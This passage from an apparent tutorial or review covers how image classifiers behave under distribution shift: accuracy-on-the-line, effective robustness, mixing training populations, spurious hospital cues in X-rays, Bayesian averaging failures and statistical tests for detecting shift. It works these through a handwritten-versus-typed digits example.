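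The line fits best after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat collection | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet photographs of the same classes | 0.991 |
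| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, after ImageNet pretraining | New cameras | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, logistic regression and nearest-neighbour rules fall on the same line as deep networks when accuracy on the new population is plotted against accuracy on the familiar one. Training for longer, changing the size of the network or using more images from the familiar population moves a model along this line but not off it. By analogy, a developer who adds more handwritten digits could expect some improvement on typed digits, but only as much as the line predicts. The analogy is loose because Miller and colleagues did not test a change from photographs to drawings or from handwriting to type.

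They offer a simple model of why a line appears. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is a vector of d numbers with mean yμ and independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx, and its accuracy is Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)). In the new population, the mean becomes y(aμ + bΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes cσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

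Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) · cos(angle between θ and Δ)

The classifier's training data contain no information about Δ. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the cosine is close to zero and only the first term is left. That term is a straight line with slope a/c, whatever method produced θ. One of the paper's simulations has a slope of 0.7, which turns an old accuracy of 80% into 72%, 90% into 82% and 99% into 95%.

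The same formula suggests when the line should fail. The last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so the prediction is less precise for a head on 84 features than for one on thousands. The cosine can be large if an adversary chooses Δ after seeing the classifier. Pretraining on other data can also supply information about Δ, so a network can then lie above the line.

Pretraining does not always have this effect. When Miller and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 or FMoW, accuracy rose on both the original and the shifted test sets, but the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. On iWildCam, pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet photographs show animals and scenes from more viewpoints than the training cameras do, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly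 overhead.

### Effective robustness

The line makes it possible to separate two achievements that a single accuracy mixes together. A network may do better on the new population merely because it is a better classifier in general, or because the shift harms it less. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define

effective robustness = accuracy on the new population − accuracy that the line predicts

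Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on new images minus the accuracy predicted from its accuracy on the original images. Two hypothetical networks illustrate the need for this measure. The first falls from 80% on the original images to 75% on the new ones, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images but loses almost three times as many points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2 (new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2) predicts 68.6% for the first network and 79.7% for the second. Effective robustness is therefore +6.4 points for the first and −3.7 points for the second.

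A method with high effective robustness can still be useless if it lowers accuracy on both the original and the new images, so Taori and colleagues also compare each network with its ordinary version on the new images. This comparison matters for adversarial training, which adds small harmful changes to the training images. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on neighbouring video frames, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than ordinary ones. On ImageNet-R, adversarial training similarly reduced the gap from 56 points to 43.5 but lowered accuracy on renditions.

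Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which used a method meant to increase robustness. On natural shifts, most of these methods gave no effective robustness. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, where the best networks gained between 1.1 and 2.1 points on new data sets. Even this did not help reliably, since of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other −0.23.

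Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the conclusion about robustness methods because training with strong distortions raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than 10 points, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Both findings can be correct, since the natural test sets of Taori and colleagues consist of ordinary photographs and video frames, whereas ImageNet-R changes texture, which the distortions also alter. The shop-front results support this reading, because the same kind of training helped little when the country changed.

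### Where the line breaks

Besides Camelyon17, the clearest failure of the linear fit that Miller and colleagues report is on CIFAR-10 with random noise added, where R² is 0.44. The noise was equally strong in every direction, while real photographs vary far more in some directions than others. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their model, which predicts a line if the variation changes only in size and not in shape.

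The experiments did not fully explain why the relation is loose on Camelyon17. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten it, and strong distortions of the training images reduced the spread without removing it. One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital are similar, which makes the effective number of test images smaller than the actual number. Adding near-copies to the CIFAR-10 test set to imitate this did increase the spread.

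The way a test set's images were selected can also bend the line. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger networks.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can even make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data negatively correlated. It also proves a lower bound on the new error for a linear classifier. The negative correlation probably arises because a model fits the noise by giving weight to features unrelated to the label. Those weights do little harm on familiar images but become harmful when the nuisance features change. If a handwritten training set contained many wrong labels, the head with the best handwritten accuracy could therefore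 be a worse choice for typed digits.

### Renderings that a web-trained model has already seen

The networks in these experiments date from 2012 to 2021, so vision models from 2025 and 2026 may score higher. A high score from a current model would also need a different interpretation, because the model may have been trained on drawings. ImageNet contains almost no drawings because its annotators were told to exclude them, but developers of large vision models often train on images from the open web, where drawings, paintings and toys are common.

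Hendrycks and colleagues ran into this problem in 2020. A network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images could do better on ImageNet-R, but Instagram contains renditions, so they did not count the result as evidence that pretraining on photographs prepares a network for drawings. The test images in ImageNet-R come mostly from Flickr, and those in ImageNet-Sketch come from Google Images, so a web-trained model has probably seen many pictures in the same styles, and perhaps some of the test images.

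Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. A convincing test would be to remove every drawing from the training data, just as BREEDS withholds whole subtypes, then retrain the model and compare the two versions. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and the test also requires a reliable way to find the drawings.

The evidence from CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions, is somewhat ambiguous. Miller and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10 photographs without training either on that set. Both lay slightly above the usual line, but below ImageNet networks tested the same way. The ImageNet networks had not seen CIFAR-10 images either, yet they still lost accuracy on the repeat collection, which suggests that its images are somewhat harder for them.

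Prior exposure would help the office with typed and handwritten forms. Typed characters are common on the web, so the training images of an extractor trained on web data very likely include typed digits, and its accuracy on them would not depend on generalising from handwriting. Tissue images from a new hospital are far less likely to be in any web data, so prior exposure is much less likely to help with them.

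## Adding the second population to the training data

The obvious response to poor accuracy on typed digits is to add some to the training set. As their share α rises from zero, several things happen at once:

- Coverage improves. Training can build features for serifs and flags, and it fits the head in the region where typed digits fall.
- The populations compete. If the model cannot fit both, gains on typed digits cost accuracy on handwriting, as in the straight-line example.
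- False cues may appear. If most of the typed images are 7s, typed rendering itself comes to predict "7".

Coverage can improve even when the second population is a very small share of the training data. The 280 real images from which Prabhu, Han and colleagues' network learned to recognize the handwritten Gujarati 6 were about 0.2% of its training set. Competition matters more as the share grows. The strength of a false cue depends mainly on which digits the typed images show.

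### Taking the drawings out of web data

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test suggested above for web-trained models, removing the drawings and retraining (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They started with LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web images. An annotator sorted 19,000 of these images into photographs, renditions and ambiguous images, judging mainly by whether fine texture was preserved. The researchers then trained classifiers to sort the rest, with thresholds strict enough for 98% precision.

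LAION-Natural contains 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition contains 16 million renditions. The other 64% of LAION-200M is in neither set. By the same strict standard, renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M but only 0.4% of ImageNet's training images.

They trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a caption for each class name, so it needs no separately fitted head. The accuracies below are averaged over several test sets, from which the researchers also removed images of the wrong kind.

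| Training images | Share of renditions | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | about 0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

At this scale, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The random sample did nearly as well on renditions with a much smaller share of them, which suggests that most of the gain comes from the first renditions added. However, the random sample also contained many ambiguous images, some of which combine photographic and drawn elements.

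Adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. On most rendition test sets, the model trained only on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size, and this ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. Removing only near-copies of the test images is a much weaker test, because it can leave many renditions in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found about 11 million in a data set from earlier work that had been filtered only in this way.

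They also varied the ratio of renditions to photographs at a fixed total size. The paper's text gives the best ratio for overall accuracy as 1:3 to 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as 1:1 to 3:1. Both ranges include equal shares. They apply to someone who cares about both populations about equally, and an office with few typed forms may not.

When the researchers instead added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models trained with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Photographs therefore do help a model learn to classify renditions, but very inefficiently.

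The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not match the objects in the two sets. If web drawings show different objects from web photographs, part of the difference in accuracy comes from the objects and not the rendering.

### Which classes the new images show

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) controlled the classes in the training data as well as the style. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet, a collection of images covering 345 classes in six styles. In the experiment below, the test images were always sketches of the same classes, and the model could answer with any DomainNet class.

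| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches including the tested classes | 44.3% |

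Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned to assign every sketch to a class it had seen in sketches. Sketches of objects outside DomainNet can't cause this error in the test, because their classes are not among the possible answers. That may explain part of the improvement. But the model trained on these sketches and four other styles also did 6.8 points better than the one trained without sketches, so sketches of unrelated objects do seem to help the model classify sketches.

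For digits, this means that adding typed digits from 0 through 4 to the training data might make the classifier worse on typed 7s. When typed digits are scarce, typed letters could be a safer way to train the feature extractor on typed characters, although this is a guess.

Quick line drawings from DomainNet were a more extreme case. A model trained on quick drawings of some classes reached 50.7% on new drawings of those classes and 1.7% on drawings of the others. Some of its training captions named the image's style. A second model, whose captions never named the style, reached 46.2% and 0.7%. Its internal computations for quick drawings overlapped less with those for other styles. It had apparently learned a partly separate method that worked only for the classes with quick drawings in the training data. Adding typed examples of a few digits may therefore not help a model recognize other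 typed digits.

### When rendering predicts the label

Suppose 70% of the typed training images are 7s and the other nine digits share the remaining 30% equally, while all ten digits are equally common in handwriting. A typed training image is then 0.70 / 0.033 = 21 times as likely to be a 7 as a 1.

Suppose an image's shape favours "1" over "7" by 10 to 1. If the image is handwritten, a classifier choosing between these two digits should give "1" a probability of 10/11, or 91%. If it is typed, the odds become 21 to 10 in favour of "7", so the classifier should give "7" a probability of 68%. A linear head can make this change with a feature for typed rendering that raises the score for "7" by log 21, or about 3, relative to the score for "1".

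The cue is accurate on the training mixture but fails when the typed digits in use are evenly distributed. The cue's factor of 21 makes little difference if the shape favours "1" by 10,000 to 1, so the cue is most harmful where the features don't separate the digits well.

Chest X-rays are a real example of this problem. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used X-ray collections from four sources, which they treated as four hospitals. They trained a network to detect a disease using images from one hospital, then added training images from a second. They tested the network on images from both hospitals, with and without the added training images, and measured worst-group accuracy over four groups, the diseased and healthy images from each of the two hospitals.

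Adding images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%, even though it made the training images more like the test images. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

Diseases are more common at some hospitals than others. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the images from one source and 1.3% of those from another. A network can use this difference by identifying the hospital and predicting disease more often for the first source. This raises accuracy on diseased images from the first source and healthy images from the second, but lowers it on healthy images from the first and diseased images from the second. Accuracy changed in this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmful cases.

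The hospital was also much easier to detect than the disease. A linear classifier using the networks' internal features could identify the hospital almost perfectly but the disease with only 70–80% accuracy. An 8 by 8 pixel crop from the centre of an X-ray was enough to tell one pair of hospitals from the other pair with 99.6% accuracy.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to this false cue, but prevalence could also matter more directly. A network trained on a smaller share of diseased images will tend to classify fewer images as diseased, which lowers accuracy on the diseased groups whether or not it detects the hospital. Median worst-group accuracy was only 16% for pneumonia and 36% for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). Added data nearly always helped with cardiomegaly but seldom with pneumonia. This fits the calculation above, because cardiomegaly is easier to see, so a cue is less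 useful to the network.

Digits are easier still, so a moderate imbalance among typed digits may do little harm, but a strong one can sharply reduce accuracy. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) reports that on a coloured version of MNIST, ordinary training reached 27.8% accuracy on average and 0.0% on the worst group.

### Balancing the labels

The natural precaution is to make each digit as common among the typed images as among the handwritten ones. Compton and colleagues did the equivalent by discarding images until the disease was equally common in both hospitals' images. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy, balancing beat the unbalanced mixture 45 times but beat training on a single hospital only 33 times. In the other 61 cases, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded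 useful images.

Balancing can also fail because it makes hospital and disease independent over the whole data set, but they may still be related among images that look alike. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that this can happen when the hospital can't be fully determined from the image. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the disease for which the network's features were least informative about the hospital. This is less of a concern for digits, because whether a digit is typed is nearly always obvious from the image.

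Equal shares are not always the right target either. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, found that sampling every combination of bird and background at the same rate greatly improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But when they classified research paper titles into 172 categories, sampling every category at the same rate gave very poor results. The test data was also uneven, with category proportions closer to those in the training data than to equal shares.

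### Choosing a source to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied models that predict deaths in intensive care from the records of 12 hospitals rather than from images. Unlike Compton and colleagues, they tested only on the original hospital. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

With logistic regression, records from one particular hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. In another test, the AUC at one hospital was 0.842 with its own records alone, 0.855 after adding the three most similar hospitals and 0.826 after adding the three least similar. (The paper's text calls both additions the "worst three", but this must be a slip for the higher figure.)

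To measure similarity, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its average score. This score correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUC from training at one hospital and testing at another. Even at the hospital where the three similar additions raised the AUC, they lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500, although the groups were small.

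Adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved one of their neural networks. This would be expected if a more flexible model is harmed less by competition, but a single hospital is weak evidence.

### How batch normalisation mixes the populations

Competition can arise inside a network as well as in its head. Batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks, rescales each unit's response z using the mean μ and variance σ² of that unit over a batch of training images:

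output = γ(z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During use, the network normally replaces the batch values with running averages saved during training.

Suppose a unit's response is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both populations, but its mean is 1 on handwritten digits and 5 on typed ones. If a fraction α of the mixture is typed, the mean of the mixture is 1 + 4α and the variance is 1 + 16α(1 − α). With equal shares, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.

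After normalisation (with γ = 1 and β = 0), the unit's values have a mean of −0.89 on handwritten digits and +0.89 on typed digits, each with a standard deviation of 0.45. Most networks then set negative values to zero, so the unit outputs zero on about 98% of the handwritten images, compared with 50% if the batch contained only handwriting. On typed images it is almost always active. The unit once distinguished among handwritten digits, but it now mainly detects whether a digit is typed, which the network could use as a false cue.

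Training can adjust γ and β, but each unit has only one pair. Setting γ to 2.24 and β to 2 restores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for handwriting, but leaves typed digits with a mean of 4. Putting the two populations in separate batches doesn't solve the problem either. Each batch is then normalised correctly during training, but the stored mean used at inference is still 3, which is wrong for both populations.

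This led researchers to keep separate means and variances for each population while sharing the filters. This method requires identifying which population each image comes from, which is difficult mainly for fonts that imitate handwriting.

The mechanism doesn't affect most vision transformers, because they use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance within each image rather than across the batch.

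### When the training shares should differ from the shares in use

Even without competition or false cues, matching the training proportions to those in the test data may not be the best choice. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on different proportions can improve test performance, even if learning one population doesn't help with the other.

In a simple hypothetical case, 90% of the digits a model classifies in use are handwritten and 10% are typed, and the developer can label 10,000 training images. The model has enough capacity for both populations, and its error rate on each is 100 divided by the number of training images from that population.

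| Typed share in training | Error on handwritten | Error on typed | Average error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 1.33% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

On average, the matched share of 10% typed images is no better than equal shares, and 25% is better than both. At the matched share, an extra typed image reduces the average error nine times as much as an extra handwritten image, because the training data contains so few typed images.

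In general, with shares p_k in use and q_k in training, the average error is proportional to Σ p_k / q_k, which is lowest when q_k is proportional to √p_k. The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best typed share is 25%. If the error fell more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of images, the best typed share would be about 19%. A developer who wanted to minimize the error on the worst group would choose 50% here.

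The calculation applies to collecting new images, since showing the network the same 1,000 typed images two and a half times is not equivalent to having 2,500 different ones. It also assumes that each population's error keeps falling towards zero as data are added. If the model is misspecified and data are plentiful, the average error is lowest when each population's share of the training data matches its share in use, as in the straight-line example.

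In the invented case, the right shares reduce the error by a fifth however many images there are. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, ask when a second data set can make the error fall at a faster *rate*. They study covariate shift in a well-specified linear regression on many features, where the true relation between features and outcome is the same in every population but the features vary by different amounts.

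For a target population with n₁ examples and an auxiliary one with n₂, let a_j and b_j be the variances of feature j in the two populations, with the features in decreasing order of a_j. With noise of variance 1 and a bounded set of possible relations, their result says that the best achievable error on the target is, up to a constant factor,

min over m of [ a_{m+1} + Σ_{j ≤ m} a_j / (n₁a_j + n₂b_j) ]

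The learner estimates the effects of the first m features and ignores the rest. Each estimate becomes more accurate as the total information from both data sets increases. If a feature hardly varies in the target population but varies a lot in the auxiliary one, a modest auxiliary sample can provide more information about its effect than a large target sample.

For example, let a_j = j⁻³, b_j = j^(−1.5) and n₂ = n₁^0.75. The error shrinks like n₁^(−0.75) with either data set alone and like n₁^(−0.83) with both. With a million target examples and about 32,000 auxiliary ones, the formula gives an error about a third as large as with the target data alone. Combining the data helps because the target examples measure the common features well and the auxiliary examples measure the rare ones.

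Wu and colleagues conclude that a faster rate requires the right combination of feature variances and sample sizes. They report a qualitatively similar advantage in small experiments with language models. Their theory assumes that there are no false cues and that the model can always represent the true relation, so it leaves out the main causes of the harm on the chest X-rays.

### What decides between help and harm

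Whether adding typed digits helps depends mainly on how strongly being typed correlates with the label, the model's capacity, and the proportion of training images that are typed. The correlation is the easiest to check, because a developer can count how often each digit occurs in each rendering before training. If 7s dominate the typed images, collecting other typed digits is better than discarding 7s, because it removes the correlation without losing data.

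To check whether one model has enough capacity for both populations, the developer can train one model on handwriting, one on type and one on both, using as many images of each population in the joint model as in the separate ones. If the joint model does as well on each population as the separate models do, the populations compete negligibly for capacity. It then makes sense to make typed images a larger share of the training data than they are in use.

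If the joint model does worse, choosing the proportion means trading accuracy on one population for accuracy on the other. This is more likely with a frozen extractor and a linear head than with a network whose layers are all trained on both populations. The LAION models, which learned all their features from the mixture, lost less than a point on photographs when renditions made up 23% of their training images. A linear head with 850 parameters on frozen features learned from handwriting can adapt far less.

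## Whether the shift shows in confidence scores and statistical tests

An office that starts receiving typed digits has no labels for them, but it can check the classifier's confidence in each image or compare the new images with the handwritten ones from training. Either method might reveal the shift, but each misses some kinds of shift.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence in an image is the highest of its ten probabilities. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 90%. The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, sorts n images into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

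ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

A classifier can be calibrated on one population and badly miscalibrated on another. In the invented example of 1s and 7s, 98% of the handwritten images with feature vector z are 1s, compared with 40% of the typed ones. A head fitted to handwriting gives "1" a probability of 0.98 at z, which is correct for handwriting but 58 percentage points too high for type. Typed and handwritten images at z get the same confidence, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

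Even when the features differ, the softmax can assign higher confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. The scores are linear in the features, so if the constants b are zero, doubling every feature doubles every score. The scores in the first section (4, 2 and eight zeros) gave the top digit 78%. Doubling them gives it 98%, and tripling them 99.7%. The calculation doesn't use the distance to the training images, so an image unlike all of them can still get a confidence near 100% if it is far from the boundaries between digits.

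The best-known measurements come from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019), which compared many methods. Calibration generally worsened as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar images did not guarantee good calibration on shifted ones. Deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks, stayed comparatively well calibrated.

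Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested whether low confidence can identify unfamiliar images. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, then tested them on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and on images of house numbers. If their metric has its usual meaning, their table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the confidence threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

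| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 57.9% | 62.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 49.0% | 45.3% |
| Bayesian network | 45.7% | 29.9% |

The ordinary network's confidence scores failed to flag more than half of the unfamiliar images, even though house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. Typed digits resemble handwritten ones much more closely, so confidence would probably be less reliable for detecting that shift. Larger and newer networks may do better.

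### Bayesian averaging

The Bayesian network has the best results in the table, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect this. Ordinary training produces one set of weights. A Bayesian network starts from a prior distribution over weights w, updates it with the training data to get a posterior, and averages its predictions over the posterior:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

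Many settings of the weights fit the handwritten digits about equally well. If their predictions for a typed digit differ, the average prediction should be less certain, as is appropriate for an unfamiliar image.

But the average can also be much less accurate. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trained Bayesian networks on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples weights from close to the true posterior. Their convolutional network had the same layout as the one in the first section, with an 84-unit layer before the head. They compared the Bayesian networks with networks using the single most probable setting of the weights, which ordinary training with a penalty on large weights aims to find.

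The Bayesian networks did well on the MNIST test digits. On cropped, greyscale images of house numbers, the convolutional ones were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than networks trained the ordinary way. When artificial fog or extra brightness was added to the MNIST digits, one Bayesian version did no better than random guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

The cause is easiest to follow in a fully connected network, where every pixel has its own weight in each first-layer unit:

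1. The corner pixels are zero in every MNIST training image, so their weights always multiply zero.
2. The training data therefore contain no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior.
3. Ordinary training with a penalty pushes the weights to zero. Bayesian sampling draws them at random from the prior, which in the main MNIST experiments had a standard deviation of 0.1.
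4. When the corners light up in use, the ordinary network ignores them, but each sampled network adds a random amount to its units.

Suppose 64 such pixels light up to an intensity of 1. The random amount then has a standard deviation of √64 × 0.1 = 0.8. Averaging over many samples does not remove its effect, because the network sets negative values to zero. A unit that should output zero instead outputs 0.8/√(2π), or about 0.32, on average.

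In a linear model the random amounts would cancel. Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression, an input outside the range of the training data gets the same average prediction as it would from ordinary training, only with more uncertainty. This is the protection people hope for from Bayesian methods. A Bayesian linear head on frozen features might provide some of it, for example when a serif feature that was always zero in training becomes active.

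However, dead pixels cannot explain the result on house numbers. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so each of its weights is applied to nonblank pixels somewhere in the training images. The fully connected networks, which dead pixels should affect most, showed no gap on house numbers.

For convolutional networks, the pattern within each 5 by 5 patch matters. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so some combinations of the 25 pixel values are nearly constant over all the patches in MNIST. Filter weights along those combinations stay at the prior, and they add noise when a new image breaks the pattern. The sampled weights matched the prior in these directions, while ordinary training had set them close to zero. As this account predicts, moving a digit sideways did little harm because it leaves the patches unchanged, while random noise did a lot of harm.

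Typed digits in the MNIST format fill the same box as handwritten ones, so the corners of the image stay dark. The typed digits' even edges may still produce unfamiliar patches. The Bayesian disadvantage would probably be smaller on typed digits than on house numbers, but these experiments do not measure it.

The Bayesian networks did somewhat better on calibration than on accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, they were on average better calibrated than a single ordinary network. They were much worse calibrated than deep ensembles under heavy corruption, and for two kinds of corruption they were also worse calibrated than the single network.

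Izmailov and colleagues also proposed a prior with little variance in the directions where training images hardly vary. On MNIST with random noise, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with fog and brightness, which raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel shifts a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights, and this prior does not keep that sum small.

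### Matching the features in use to those in training

Wang and Aitchison left the prior alone and changed the features at the time of use. For a single feature h, their method, ShiftMatch, computes

new h = (h − mean in use) × (SD in training / SD in use) + mean in training

where SD is the standard deviation. The full version also matches how values at different positions in the image vary together, and the network applies it at every layer. It leaves the training data unchanged, so it works with weights that someone has already sampled.

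At the highest level of corruption on CIFAR-10, ShiftMatch raised the accuracy of the Bayesian network by 24.6 points and that of a deep ensemble by 12.4 points. The Bayesian network had been less accurate than the ensemble, but with ShiftMatch the two performed about equally. Matching only the mean and variance of each channel raised accuracy by 21.9 and 10.6 points respectively, so most of the benefit came from the simplest part of the method.

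With enough images, ShiftMatch can in theory undo a blur that is uniform across the image. A uniform filter cannot turn handwriting into print, though, and the main experiments tested artificial corruptions, not the shift from MNIST to house numbers.

ShiftMatch also needs a batch of images that all have the same shift, so mixed populations are a problem. In the earlier batch normalisation example, a unit had a mean of 1 on handwritten digits and 5 on typed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. If a batch is entirely typed, ShiftMatch moves the typed mean to 1, as intended. An evenly mixed batch has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so ShiftMatch moves the typed mean to 1.89 and the handwritten mean to 0.11. The handwritten digits also lose more than half of their spread, although they needed no correction. To avoid this, the office would have to separate the typed images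 first.

### Bayesian inference with a misspecified model

The MNIST networks failed even though good weights existed, since ordinary training found them. Bayesian inference can also fail because the model is misspecified, without any difference between training and use. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed this with a mixture of two groups:

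- In half of the data, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and y is random noise around zero.
- The other half of the points lie exactly at (0, 0).

The model consists of polynomials of various degrees, with noise that is equally strong everywhere. The true curve, y = 0, is the simplest of these polynomials, and only the assumption about the noise is wrong. Yet as the amount of data grew, the posterior shifted towards more and more complex polynomials, which predicted badly. When the researchers left out the points at (0, 0), standard Bayesian inference did very well. Adding these easy, noise-free examples therefore made the predictions worse, even though they all lie on the true curve.

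The failure is possible because a Bayesian average of many curves can behave differently from every curve in the family. Here the average had a better logarithmic loss than the best single curve and, for the same reason, a worse squared error. Roughly speaking, curves that agree near zero and disagree elsewhere can together resemble noise that varies with x.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to temper the posterior by giving the likelihood an exponent η:

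posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η to 1 gives standard Bayesian inference, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η from the data. In an example with 100 points, it chose about 0.4, and the predictions were good. They say further study is needed to determine whether the problem occurs in real data.

Tempering the likelihood would not help with dead pixels, because the likelihood does not depend on their weights for any value of η. Izmailov and colleagues instead tried a "cold" posterior with a temperature of 0.01, which concentrates the distribution rather than spreading it out. This improved performance under some kinds of noise but reduced it under other corruptions, with no significant improvement on average.

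### Comparing two sets of images

A two-sample test needs no labels and estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets of images came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* compares a baseline that tests the raw pixels with versions that first reduce each image to a few numbers and test those instead. Across the shifts in that study, the best representation was the softmax outputs of a classifier that the developer already has.

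For digits, that means ten numbers per image. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one of them at a time, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

Z = max over t of |F_training(t) − F_use(t)|

Ten separate tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm up to 40% of the time if they were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the office would act only if some p-value fell below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

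Another option is to test all the numbers together with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when images resemble others from their own set more than images from the other set. To get a p-value, the test shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the discrepancy is at least as large as it was before shuffling.

A small share of typed digits is much harder to detect than a complete change. If a fraction α of the new images is typed, the gap Z shrinks to α times its value for typed images alone. Suppose Z is 0.5 for one output when all the new images are typed, and the office compares m new images with 10,000 handwritten ones. The threshold for Z at the 0.005 level is about 1.73 × √(1/m + 1/10,000). With half of the new images typed, the gap is 0.25 and reaches the threshold at about 50 new images. With a tenth typed, the gap is 0.05 and reaches it at about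 1,400. At these sizes, this output would trigger the alarm only about half the time.

### What a test on features can miss

Different images can get the same numbers when each image is reduced to only a few, so a shift in the images may not show up in those numbers. *Failing Loudly* acknowledges this but speculates that such cases are exceedingly unlikely unless someone constructs them on purpose.

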